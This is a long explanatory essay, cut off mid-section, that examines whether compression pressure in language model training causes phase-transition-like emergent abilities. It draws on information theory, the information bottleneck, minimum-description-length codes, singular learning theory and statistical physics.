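# Phase transitions and emergent capabilities in scaling language models: the compression argument and its evidence

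## The compression argument and the terms needed to judge it

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Developers train a model by feeding it text, often trillions of tokens, and adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it, also called weights) so that the tokens that actually come next receive higher probabilities. Three common measures of scale are the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Larger models showed abilities that smaller ones lacked, and researchers reported that some of these abilities appeared abruptly as scale increased.

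One proposed explanation, the compression argument, holds that a trained model is a compressed form of its training data, that compressing the data harder into the weights produces qualitatively new internal structure, and that this structure appears suddenly, as liquid water does when steam condenses. The argument combines a theorem, an analogy with physics, and claims about real models that measurements can check. Judging it requires care with terms, because "compression", "phase transition" and "emergent" each have more than one meaning in this literature.

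### Why predicting text and compressing it are the same task

A good code for text uses few bits for likely continuations and many for unlikely ones. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the ideal code length for an event of probability p is −log₂ p bits. A token to which the model gave probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1024 takes ten.

Arithmetic coding encodes a whole message with less than two bits of overhead beyond Shannon's ideal. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives the first letter, A, a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the interval from 0 to 0.45. Given A, the model gives I a probability of 0.6, and the coder narrows the interval to 0.09 to 0.36. The width of this interval, 0.27, is the product of the two probabilities.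 At the end of the text, the coder writes a short binary number that lies inside the final interval, which takes about −log₂ w bits for an interval of width w. A decoder with the same model repeats the narrowing and recovers every letter.

Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the cost of a text x₁, …, xₙ is

code length ≈ Σᵢ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

This sum corresponds to the model's cross-entropy on the text, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes, and cross-entropy is the loss that developers minimise in training. Training loss is therefore a code length, up to a change of units. Conversely, any compressor can act as a predictor if one gives each continuation a probability of 2^−n, where n is the number of extra bits the compressor needs to encode it. Delétang and colleagues used the ordinary file compressor gzip in this way to continue half-finished images, with noisy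 results. They also point out that no strong theoretical guarantee connects a good compression rate with good generated output.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that such a model ends with a loss of 1.8 nats per token, where a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts this to 2.6 bits per token, so encoding 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.9 × 10¹³ bits. Without a model, picking each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take 16.6 bits, or 2.5 × 10¹⁴ bits in total. The model's weights, at 16 bits each, take up 1.1 × 10¹² bits.

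The weights are thus about 35 times smaller than the code for the text and have room for less than a tenth of a bit per training token, so they cannot contain the training text. The weights and code together reproduce the text exactly, which is lossless compression. The weights alone can hold only a lossy summary, as a JPEG file keeps the look of a photograph but discards fine variations of colour. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, a companion essay to a research paper, compares tens of terabytes of training text with a resulting model on the order of gigabytes.

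The training loss leaves out part of the compressed size. As *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) sets out, the full size is the description of the model plus the code length of the data given the model. In the example, with 15 trillion tokens, the weights add only 3%, but on a small file they make up almost all of the total. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, compressed one gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for gzip on the whole file. When they counted the weights at two bytes each, Chinchilla's figure rose to 14,008%. The standard loss doesn't include the size of the weights, so minimising it puts no direct pressure on the model to be simple. Any such pressure comes from the fixed number of weights and from the way the training procedure searches over their possible values.

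### Three things that "more compression" can mean

The simplest meaning of better compression is fewer bits per token, which is the same as a lower loss on text. The equivalence between compression and prediction covers only this one of the three meanings.

People also say a model compresses harder when it is trained on more tokens per parameter. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Later developers used far more tokens per parameter, partly because smaller models are cheaper to run.

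| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | about 210 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2.46 trillion | about 350 |

Finally, compression can mean that a model's weights can be described more briefly, or that its representations (the patterns of activity that an input produces) keep less detail about the input. A network can have either low loss or this internal compression without the other.

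These quantities can move separately, and a short calculation shows how. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens by the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant because the two exponents are nearly equal, and that a ratio of 20 corresponds to B ≈ 2.85A with exponents of about 0.35. If one puts these values in and sets D = 20N, the two shrinking terms become equal and the loss is E + 2A/N^0.35. Now make the model ten times larger and give it ten times the data. Tokens per parameter stay at 20, while the removable part of the loss shrinks by a factor of 10^0.35, or 2.2. Bits per token fall with no change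 at all in how much data each parameter has to absorb.

The two measures moved in opposite directions in the models that made abrupt gains famous. Several model families of that period, including GPT-3, used the same number of training tokens at every size. With 300 billion tokens each, a 13-billion-parameter model has 23 tokens per parameter and the 175-billion-parameter model has 1.7. The larger model gained the abilities despite having less data per parameter. If harder compression explains those gains, it must mean fewer bits per token or simpler representations, because data per parameter fell as the models grew.

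Within a single training run, loss can also fall while a model's representations become more complex, so a falling loss does not show whether they are becoming simpler. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) estimated how much information the representations of OLMo2 7B, an openly documented model, carried about their input at successive points in training. The amount rose at first, which means the representations grew more complex while the model's predictions improved, and later fell slowly. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters struggled to reach meaningful compression in the later phase.

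### Steam, water and the vocabulary of phase transitions

A phase transition is a change in a system's organisation at a threshold. The control parameter is the quantity an experimenter varies to cause the transition, and the order parameter is the quantity that distinguishes one phase from the other. When steam cools at atmospheric pressure, for example, temperature is the control parameter and density can serve as the order parameter. The steam contracts only a little until it reaches 100 °C, where it condenses into liquid about 1,600 times as dense.

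Condensation is a first-order transition, which means that the order parameter jumps. As steam condenses, it releases a large, fixed amount of energy per kilogram, called latent heat. The temperature stays constant while steam and liquid coexist. In a continuous transition, the order parameter grows from zero without a jump. For example, iron becomes magnetic below its Curie temperature, and its magnetisation rises steeply from zero as it cools. Both are phase transitions, so a phase transition does not necessarily involve a jump.

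A system that can jump between two states can sometimes also move between them gradually. On a diagram of temperature and pressure, the line separating steam from liquid water ends at the critical point, at about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres. An experimenter can turn steam into liquid water without an abrupt change by changing its temperature and pressure along a path around that point. Whether a system jumps can therefore depend on the path through its control parameters as well as on where it starts and finishes.

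First-order transitions can also be delayed. Clean vapour may stay vapour below its condensation temperature, which is called supercooling. Forming a droplet lowers the free energy in proportion to the droplet's volume but raises it in proportion to its surface area. In a very small droplet the surface effect is larger, so the droplet tends to evaporate. Only a droplet that happens to pass a critical size keeps growing. This first step is called nucleation, and a grain of dust speeds it up by giving the droplet a surface to form on. A delay followed by an abrupt change is therefore normal for a first-order transition, and a suitable seed shortens the delay.

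Strictly, only infinitely large systems have transitions this sharp. In a simplified picture where N molecules are either all liquid or all vapour, the odds in favour of liquid are exp(NΔ/kT). Here Δ is how much lower the free energy per molecule is in the liquid than in the vapour (the phase with the lower free energy is the stable one), T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. For any finite N, the odds change smoothly with temperature. They shift from favouring one phase to favouring the other over a range of temperatures that narrows roughly as 1/N. This range is too narrow to measure for the water in a kettle, but small systems show a gradual crossover. Physicists therefore test for a transition by repeating the measurement at several system sizes and checking whether the crossover steepens in the expected way.

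Language models are finite, so we cannot tell from a single steep curve whether they undergo a transition in this sense. The test is awkward to set up when the control parameter is model size, because the quantity we vary is also the one that should go to infinity.

Many papers on neural networks use a looser definition. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) count any sudden shift in qualitative behaviour as a phase transition if it occurs as a control parameter varies. They compared a model's outputs at neighbouring values of a parameter and looked for places where the distribution of outputs changed most. When they asked an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B whether a number was larger than 42, the change peaked clearly at 42, as expected. When the prompt was a bare number, the change peaked between 2020 and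 2021 in every Pythia model they tried, probably because Pythia's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, encodes numbers up to 2020 as one token and larger ones as two. Both peaks are transitions under the loose definition, but neither has much in common with condensation.

### Wissner-Gross's argument

The fullest statement of the compression argument is an essay of July 2026 by the physicist and computer scientist Alex Wissner-Gross, *How to Compress AI Timelines*. It is an essay and not a study: it contains no experiments, data or derivations of its own, and it relies on the published work of others. Its steps, rearranged as premises, are these:

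1. Intelligence and compression are the same thing, because the best possible predictor works by searching for the shortest program that generates the data seen up to now.
2. The training objective of language models is a compression score, so developers who lower the loss are compressing.
3. The squeeze puts the inside of a model under pressure. Networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap, an arrangement known as superposition.
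4. As the squeeze tightens, representations jump instead of changing smoothly. Wissner-Gross credits this prediction to the information bottleneck, a method for finding the representation that keeps the most information about a target for a given amount kept about the input.
5. The products of such a jump are now visible. About a third of the way through the layers of a finished model, diffuse activity condenses into a few dozen nameable concepts, on his reading of a 2026 study by the AI company Anthropic.
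6. Abrupt gains in ability are real transitions. Critics who trace them to the choice of test score forget that in physics, too, a transition looks sharp only through the right order parameter.
7. Grokking, in which a network succeeds suddenly on unseen examples long after memorising its training examples, resembles supercooling. Structures distilled from a large model and injected into a small one should therefore set off the jump early, as dust sets off rain.

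He concludes from these that producing far more capable AI is a matter of engineering, and that people can schedule its arrival by measuring and increasing the pressure to compress.

The argument draws on work much older than language models. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that averages the forecasts of all possible programs, giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. However long the data, this predictor's code length exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, but it makes precise the idea that short descriptions predict well. In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter started a prize for compressing an extract of Wikipedia, on the view that compressing text well requires understanding it. Wissner-Gross describes AI companies as running giant versions of the Hutter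 Prize. The comparison is inexact because the prize counts the size of the decompression program, and Solomonoff's bound likewise includes program length, whereas the training loss does not count the size of the model's weights.

Of the seven premises, the one about the training objective is secure because it follows from the mathematics of coding. The premise that intelligence and compression are identical is a much stronger claim. *The Slogan Strikes Again*, a forum post sympathetic to the idea, calls it a slogan that nobody is supposed to take too literally, and defends a milder version in which a model too small to memorise its data has to learn the structure of the data instead. A reader replied that language models already beat the best humans at guessing the next piece of a text, yet humans remain more generally intelligent. If that is right, skill at compressing text and general intelligence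 are different things, though they may well be correlated. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) asserts a linear relation in its title. Such a relation would support the link between compression and intelligence but not the claim of sudden change, because a straight line has no jumps.

When steam condenses at constant pressure, its density and energy both change abruptly at the boiling point, and the drop in energy makes up most of the latent heat. The free energy stays continuous. Wissner-Gross's essay is therefore wrong to state that density jumps but energy does not. His general point, that one observable can change smoothly through a transition while another jumps, still holds if free energy replaces energy in the example. But a jump in an observable does not always reveal a transition. For example, a pass mark turns smoothly rising exam results into a sudden change from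 fail to pass.

He also calls the heat of data centres the latent heat of the squeeze, citing Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At this minimum, erasing all 3.9 × 10¹³ bits of the worked example would release about a ten-millionth of a joule, so almost all of a data centre's heat has other causes.

A deeper difficulty is that the essay uses "compression" in several senses. It refers to bits per token when the essay discusses the training objective, and to the limited width of a network when it discusses superposition. In the information bottleneck, it is a trade-off that an analyst sets by hand. The changes that compression is supposed to explain also occur in different settings. Concepts condense across the layers of one trained model, abilities improve abruptly between models of different sizes, and grokking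 happens during a training run. Each of these could involve a separate transition. To support the conclusion, someone would have to show that one control parameter drives them all, or at least that increasing compression in a specified sense causes the others.

### "Emergent" as a jump and as a compact description

The word "emergent" entered the study of language models mainly through *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. As scale increases, performance stays near random guessing up to a threshold, then rises well above chance. They call this a phase transition, loosely meaning a dramatic change that nobody would have expected from studying smaller systems.

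One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did so only at 68 billion. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored no better than chance. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, was the first to succeed. Wei and colleagues stress that such thresholds are not fixed properties of an ability, since better training data may lower them. The boiling point of water, by contrast, is fixed at a given pressure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats their definition and adds that other researchers attribute the suddenness to the choice of metric.

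Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, reject this usage. They argue that, in the older scientific sense, a property is emergent when a system's organisation allows a new and much shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. Their standard example is fluid dynamics, which predicts a fluid's behaviour from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass, instead of the position and momentum of every molecule. This definition does not require an abrupt change. They list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present: reorganisation as components are added, a critical transition, compressed internal representations that the system itself uses, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and the ability to carry skills from one task to another.

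A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. A computer program may fail every test until its author adds the last missing loop, then pass them all. Krakauer and colleagues use this case to show that a discontinuous gain need not be emergence, because the program contains no new compact description. For the reverse case, they discuss a small model that other researchers had trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The model appeared to have formed an internal picture of the board without any increase in scale. This example is contested, because a later analysis described the supposed picture as a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

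They also doubt that jumps in test scores resemble physical transitions. Temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" combines a huge body of interdependent text with billions of interdependent weights. Training also sets each weight individually from data, while water molecules are all alike and are not trained. They therefore hold that behaviour alone cannot establish a new phase and that researchers have to find the reorganisation inside the network.

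The compression argument depends on both kinds of emergence, because a compact internal structure must form and must form suddenly. A jump in a score is not evidence of either unless researchers also measure the structure. Finding a compact structure in a finished model does not show whether it formed suddenly or gradually.

### Scale, training time and layer depth

Researchers report abrupt changes in language models along three axes. On the axis of scale, each point on the graph is a separate model trained from scratch, so the curve compares the end states of different training runs rather than tracking a change within one model. Wei and colleagues' thresholds all come from comparisons of this kind.

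To study changes over training time, researchers compare copies of a single model saved at successive points in its training run. The model itself changes during the run, so analogies with supercooling and nucleation fit naturally here, because they concern how a transition unfolds in time. Grokking is a change over training time, as is the reported formation of particular circuits within a short stretch of training.

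Abrupt changes can also occur with layer depth, which is a layer's position in the model. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Once training is finished and the weights are fixed, researchers can record the activity at each layer and look for where it changes qualitatively. Wissner-Gross compares the layers to a phase diagram. But a phase diagram shows the states of one substance under conditions that an experimenter can set independently, whereas successive layers have different weights and run in a fixed order. An abrupt change between two layers may only mean that training has led them to perform different functions.

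A jump on one axis, such as training time, can produce a jump on another, such as model size, but it doesn't always. Suppose that an ability appears suddenly in every training run, and appears earlier in larger models. Researchers who compare models of many sizes after the same number of training tokens will find a threshold in scale, because models above a certain size will have gained the ability and smaller ones will not. Longer training would move the threshold to smaller models, and enough training could remove it from the comparison, although the ability would still appear suddenly within each run.

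## Information theory: does harder compression force a jump?

In *How to Compress AI Timelines*, Wissner-Gross argues from the information bottleneck that capabilities emerge suddenly. The simplest version has an exact solution, so readers can check what happens at its threshold with a calculator.

### What the bottleneck trades off

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the method in 1999. It involves an input X, a target Y that one wants to predict, and a representation T, which is a possibly noisy function of X and has no other access to Y. The best representation is the one that minimises

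I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. I(X;T) is the amount of detail T keeps about the input, and I(T;Y) is the amount of information T contains about the target. β is the maximum number of extra bits about the input that T may keep to gain one more bit about the target. A small β means hard compression. As β grows without limit, the amount of detail kept stops mattering and only prediction counts.

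T's information about Y comes only through X, so T can't contain more information about Y than about X. For any β below 1, the best representation therefore contains no information about X.

### A threshold without a jump

Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved the problem for variables with a joint normal distribution. In the smallest case, X and Y are single numbers, here with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best representation is a scaled copy of X plus noise, T = aX + ξ, where ξ has variance 1. When a is 0, T is only noise, and as a grows, T keeps more detail about X.

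When a is very small, T carries about a²/2 nats about X. It carries only 0.64 times as much about Y, because 0.64 is the square of the correlation. The first sliver of detail is worth its cost only if 0.64β is greater than 1, which puts the threshold at β = 1/0.64, or about 1.56. Above the threshold, the solution is

a² = (0.64β − 1)/0.36 and I(X;T) = ½ log₂[(β − 1) × 0.64/0.36] bits.

| β | Scale a | Detail kept about X (bits) | Information about Y (bits) |
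|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 1.21 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 3.87 | 2.00 | 0.66 |

The last column can never exceed 0.74 bits, which is everything that X reveals about Y.

At the threshold the logarithm is log₂ 1, so the new representation starts with zero bits. The scale a grows as the square root of the distance above the threshold, which is steep but continuous. The magnetisation of iron follows the same law in the simplest theory of magnets, whereas the density of steam jumps when it condenses.

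The direction is also the reverse of the essay's. Compression relaxes as β rises, so new structure appears as compression weakens. The table, read from bottom to top, shows the representation fading as compression tightens, until nothing is left at β = 1.56.

Adding dimensions adds thresholds. Chechik and colleagues illustrate their solution with four independent directions in the data, whose squared correlations with the target are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Each direction enters the representation when β reaches the inverse of its squared correlation, at 1.11, 2, 3.33 and 10. The number of dimensions therefore climbs in steps, as any whole number must, and *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes these steps as discontinuous jumps. However, each new direction enters with zero weight, and both amounts of information vary continuously throughout,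 so Chechik and colleagues class these as second-order, or continuous, transitions.

*Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) gives a geometric version for two dimensions. An ellipse represents the uncertainty that remains once T is known. Extra information shrinks the ellipse along only one axis up to the threshold, then along both axes without changing its proportions.

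One could treat model size as β, since a larger model has room for more detail. Models would then learn regularities in order of strength as they grew, which is a reasonable guess about scaling. But this version of the essay's prediction attributes new structure to extra room instead of harder compression, and each piece of structure would still start from zero.

### When the best representation does jump

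Problems with discrete categories allow both kinds of transition. An early example is deterministic annealing, a clustering method that Kenneth Rose and colleagues developed from 1990. Each data point belongs partly to every cluster, with a weight that falls with its distance d from the cluster's centre as exp(−d²/τ), where τ acts as a temperature. At high temperature, all the cluster centres sit at the mean of the data. Moving two centres a small distance ε in opposite directions changes the free energy by ε²(1 − 2σ²/τ), where σ² is the variance of the data along that line. The centres therefore stay together until τ falls below 2σ², then separate gradually from zero distance.

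In this method, structure appears on cooling, as it does with steam. But lowering the temperature corresponds to raising β, so cooling reduces compression. This may partly explain the essay's reversal.

Agmon (2023), in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation*, classified the transitions that occur when X and Y take finitely many values. One of his examples is a channel that transmits a 0 or 1 and flips it 30% of the time. Input and output have a correlation of 0.4, and the optimal representation has a single cluster until β reaches 6.25, which is again the inverse of the squared correlation. Above that value it has two clusters, which separate gradually from a common point. Agmon found continuous transitions far more often than jumps. He also argues that the number of clusters in the optimal solution never falls as β rises, so in these problems compressing harder, by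 lowering β, can merge or remove clusters but not create them.

His example of a jump is a problem where X takes two values, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and determines Y completely. The best representation is empty when β is below 1 and a full copy of Y, which contains 0.88 bits, when β is above 1. At β = 1, every mixture of the two is equally good, as steam and water can coexist at 100 °C. Agmon proves that a jump in a finite problem can occur only if the curve of the best achievable I(T;Y) against I(X;T) has a straight segment. Such segments also occur in some noisy problems, including a channel that sometimes erases its input.

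Such jumps may be common in classification. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) showed that the same jump occurs whenever the input determines the label. (The paper puts β on the other term, so its values are the inverses of those used here.) With ten equally common classes, the optimum jumps from 0 to log₂ 10 (3.32) bits at β = 1 and can stay there however large β becomes. If the input almost determines the label, the optimal solutions cluster near the same point.

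This discontinuity is real, but it gives the compression argument little support because the representation that appears is a copy of the label with no further structure. The jump also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. The optimum jumps if the experimenter sets β, but if I(X;T) is limited instead, every intermediate amount of information can be reached, for example by copying the label with some probability and otherwise sending a blank. Similarly, the density of boiling water jumps as a function of temperature, but someone who adds heat gradually can stop when half the water has turned to steam. Model size limits an amount of information, which seems closer to the second case.

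Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, looked for transitions in neural networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with noisy labels on 20% of the pictures. They trained a separate network at each value of β, using an approximate version of the bottleneck objective. As β increased, the two information curves showed breaks in slope, and accuracy rose in discrete jumps. In their theory, which extends the rule from the Gaussian case to non-linear relations, a threshold lies at 1/ρ², where ρ is the strongest correlation between input and label that the representation has not yet captured.

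The algorithm predicted nine transitions for CIFAR10, one fewer than the number of classes. It located the start of learning accurately but seemed to miss some later transitions. In a second experiment, on four classes of handwritten digits with different amounts of label noise, the networks learned the classes in order from least to most noisy.

A break in slope is a continuous transition, so the jumps in accuracy do not necessarily mean that the representation jumped. Accuracy counts only the label that a network ranks first. If the score of the correct label for a whole class of pictures rises from just below that of a competing label to just above it, many answers change at once.

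Developers of language models normally leave the bottleneck's penalty on detail out of the training objective. Wu and Fischer point out that the objective without that penalty is ordinary maximum likelihood, the limit of infinite β. Lowering the loss therefore doesn't change β. Researchers can still estimate how much detail a language model keeps about its input, but a change in that estimate reflects what the model has learned, not a change in β.

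### Tables, rules and the shortest description

Two-part codes, which count the description of the model as well as the code for the data, give the compression argument better support. If the model weren't counted, a program could "compress" the Hutter Prize's Wikipedia file to nothing by containing the whole text and printing it, as AI safety researcher Abram Demski explains in his essay *Condensation*.

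Suppose the data are answers to addition problems modulo 113: add two numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. The sender and receiver both know the questions, so only the answers need encoding. In a table, each answer takes log₂ 113, or 6.82 bits. A rule for modular addition has a fixed cost and then gives every answer for free. If the rule costs 30,000 bits, which would pay for 3,750 network weights at eight bits each, the shortest code for n examples has a length of

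min(6.82n, 30,000) bits.

The table is shorter up to about 4,400 examples, roughly a third of the 12,769 possible questions. After that the rule is shorter.

At the crossing both codes have the same length, so the length of the shortest code is continuous. Its slope, however, drops abruptly from 6.82 bits per example to zero, and the shortest code itself changes. Just below the crossing, it is a list of about 4,400 unrelated answers, which doesn't help with a new question, so a guess is right only once in 113 times. Just above the crossing, the shortest code answers every question correctly. Free energy in condensation is also continuous while its slopes jump.

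This version also gets the direction right, because more data favors shorter codes and, past a certain amount, makes general structure worthwhile. The threshold depends on the details. A short computer program for modular addition might take 120 bits, which would make it shorter than the table after 18 examples. A rule longer than 87,000 bits would never be the shorter option, because the complete table takes no more than that. If 5% of the answers were wrong, the code with the rule would need about 0.63 bits per example to list the exceptions, and the crossing at 4,400 examples would move to about 4,840.

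The example produces a clean jump because it allows only two options, a table and a complete rule. Suppose instead that the rules can take any number of bits, C, and that each example then needs s(C) more bits to encode. The best code for n examples minimises C + n·s(C). If every extra bit of rules helps a little, say with s(C) = k/C and k constant, the minimum is at C = √(kn), and the rules grow smoothly as data accumulate. In the modular example, s stays at 6.82 until the rule is complete and then falls to zero, so the optimum jumps from the table to the complete rule.

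Harder compression therefore forces a jump when part of a rule saves few bits without the rest. This may often be true of arithmetic, but much of language can be learned gradually. A model that has learned only that a noun or an adjective usually follows "the" saves bits, and it can add exceptions and refinements one at a time.

Training loss also leaves out the length of the rule or table, which the two-part code counts. A network whose weights can hold 50,000 bits has room for a table of about 7,300 answers. Between 4,400 and 7,300 examples, the rule is shorter than the table, but both fit in the network and both reach zero training loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the rule. Memorising everything becomes impossible only beyond 7,300 examples.

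### The Bayesian version

Neural networks have continuous weights, and nobody can count the bits in a learned rule as one counts the characters in a program. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the bit count with a measure of volume. For a region of possible weights and n training examples, the theory defines a free energy that for large n is approximately

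F = nL + λ log n.

L is the average loss per example, in nats, of the best weights in the region, and the logarithm is natural. The learning coefficient λ measures the region's complexity. A Bayesian learner, which scores every possible setting of the weights by how well it explains the data, gives each region a probability proportional to exp(−F). The free energy F is also a code length in nats, so the region with the lowest F gives the shortest code.

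The second term comes from counting how many settings of the weights are good enough. With n examples, a learner cannot reliably distinguish losses that differ by much less than 1/n. If the loss rises from its minimum as w² for some weight w, the range of acceptable values has a width proportional to n^(−1/2), and minus the logarithm of that width adds ½ log n to the description length. If the loss rises only as w⁴, the range is wider, proportional to n^(−1/4), and adds only ¼ log n. Weights in a flatter valley take fewer bits to specify because they need less precision. The coefficient of log n, λ, is half the number of parameters in ordinary statistical models, but it can be much smaller in neural networks because many combinations of weights compute the same function.

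If a simple region has L = 0.50 and λ = 10, and a complex one has L = 0.40 and λ = 100, the complex region saves 0.1 nats per example but takes 90 log n more nats to specify. The two free energies are equal when 0.1n = 90 log n, at n ≈ 8,100, where both are about 4,140 nats. The simple region has the lower free energy until n reaches that point, after which the complex one does.

The change is sharp. Near the crossing, each further example adds about 0.09 nats to the complex region's advantage, so the Bayesian learner goes from 99% confidence in the simple region to 99% confidence in the complex one within about 100 examples. The total free energy does not jump at the crossing, but the loss of the preferred region drops from 0.50 to 0.40.

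In this example, the preferred solution predicts better and becomes more complex at the same moment. The same happens in the modular example if we treat the table as a model that predicts nothing, so that every answer must be encoded in full. More data justify a larger model, and the total code is shorter than it would have been without the extra structure. Compressing harder in this sense need not make the model itself simpler.

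### The best solution and the one that training finds

Both calculations identify the best solution for a given amount of data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, lowers the loss through small changes to the weights, without comparing distant solutions to find the better one. A network that has memorised its training examples has almost no loss left to reduce, so it may keep the memorised solution long after a rule has become the shorter description, as seems to happen in grokking.

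The variable n also counts examples, not training steps. A hundred passes over the same data take a hundred times as long as one pass but leave n unchanged. When developers train a language model on text that it mostly sees once, n and training time rise together, which makes the analogy more plausible. Even then, gradient descent produces one particular network after n tokens, and that network need not resemble the Bayesian optimum for n tokens.

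Even algorithms designed to find the optimum slow down near a threshold. Agmon writes that the standard algorithm for the information bottleneck needs far more iterations there. He calls this critical slowing down, the term physicists use for materials near a continuous transition. He adds that it is harder to follow a solution as it gains a cluster than as it loses one, and compares this to how learning something relevant is harder than discarding it.

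We therefore can't predict from a crossing in the optimum whether or when a trained network will change. A network could also change suddenly during training because of how gradient descent moves, even if there is no crossing in the optimum.

### Short codes need not have separate parts

The compression argument also holds that the new structure consists of distinct, nameable concepts. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* gives a reason to doubt that compression alone would produce them. Eisenstat uses "condensation" to mean a way of organising information, not a physical transition. As Demski describes the difference, compression makes information denser, while condensation organises it into discrete parts.

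When only total length matters, the best code can mix separate pieces of information together. Suppose that each day is sunny, cloudy or rainy with equal probability. A record of five days has 3⁵ = 243 possible values, so it fits into 8 bits, which can represent 256 values. No bit in that record belongs to any particular day, so a reader who wants only Wednesday's weather has to decode the whole record. Giving each day its own 2 bits takes 10 bits in total, but lets the reader look up Wednesday directly.

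Eisenstat instead counts how much text has to be fetched to answer questions, and ignores how much is stored. Demski illustrates this with clerks at an information desk who answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook carries tags for the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook whose tags match a visitor's questions.

Suppose one question is about fluid mechanics and another is about population dynamics. Each needs 100 pages of its own, and both need the same 50 pages on differential equations. If everything is in a single volume, the clerk must fetch all 250 pages for either question. Two self-contained notebooks of 150 pages each work well for one question, but the clerk must fetch 300 pages when a visitor asks both. With three notebooks, one of them for the differential equations, the clerk fetches 150 pages for one question and 250 for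 both, which is the best result in each case. The single volume and the three notebooks both total 250 pages, so compression alone gives no reason to prefer the three notebooks.

Eisenstat proved that two systems that organise the same information nearly perfectly in this sense must have approximately matching parts. If the theorem applied to language models, it would help explain why different models might form similar concepts. Demski is cautious about this because perfect organisation isn't always possible, even approximately, and the theory ignores how much computation is needed. He also finds some of its assumptions artificial, particularly the one that visitors can ask several questions at once, which the results depend on.

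The theory exposes a tension in Wissner-Gross's essay, which uses pressure to compress to explain both why networks store concepts on top of one another and why concepts separate into droplets. If a shortage of space pushes concepts together, something else has to pull them apart. The theory, as Demski describes it, also has no control parameter or threshold, so it gives no reason to expect the separation to be sudden.

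Limited computation may also push language models towards separate concepts. A model has a fixed number of layers in which to predict the next token, so even a very short code would be of little use if it took a long computation to unpack. That would favour information that is easy to reach, and perhaps reusable parts. But this pressure would not come from compression, and it would still have to be shown to produce separate concepts in real networks.

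## Solvable models from statistical physics

In some simplified models, a theorist can derive a transition exactly instead of inferring it from a steep curve. Several of these models describe only the data source, while others describe a learner that receives more and more examples. The compression argument is about learners, so a transition in the data source supports it only indirectly.

### Freezing in the Random Energy Model

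Bernard Derrida introduced the Random Energy Model in 1980. It has 2ⁿ states, whose energies are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance n. At temperature T, the system occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−βE), where β = 1/T. Each low-energy state is therefore more probable than a typical state, but low-energy states are rare.

The number of states with energy near −en is about exp[n(ln 2 − e²/2)]. Each has weight exp(βen), so their combined weight is greatest at e = β. As the system cools, β rises and the system moves to lower energies, where there are fewer states. The expected number of states falls to roughly one at e = √(2 ln 2), about 1.18. As β passes this value, the probability goes from being spread over an enormous number of states to being nearly all in a few of the lowest, a change physicists call freezing.

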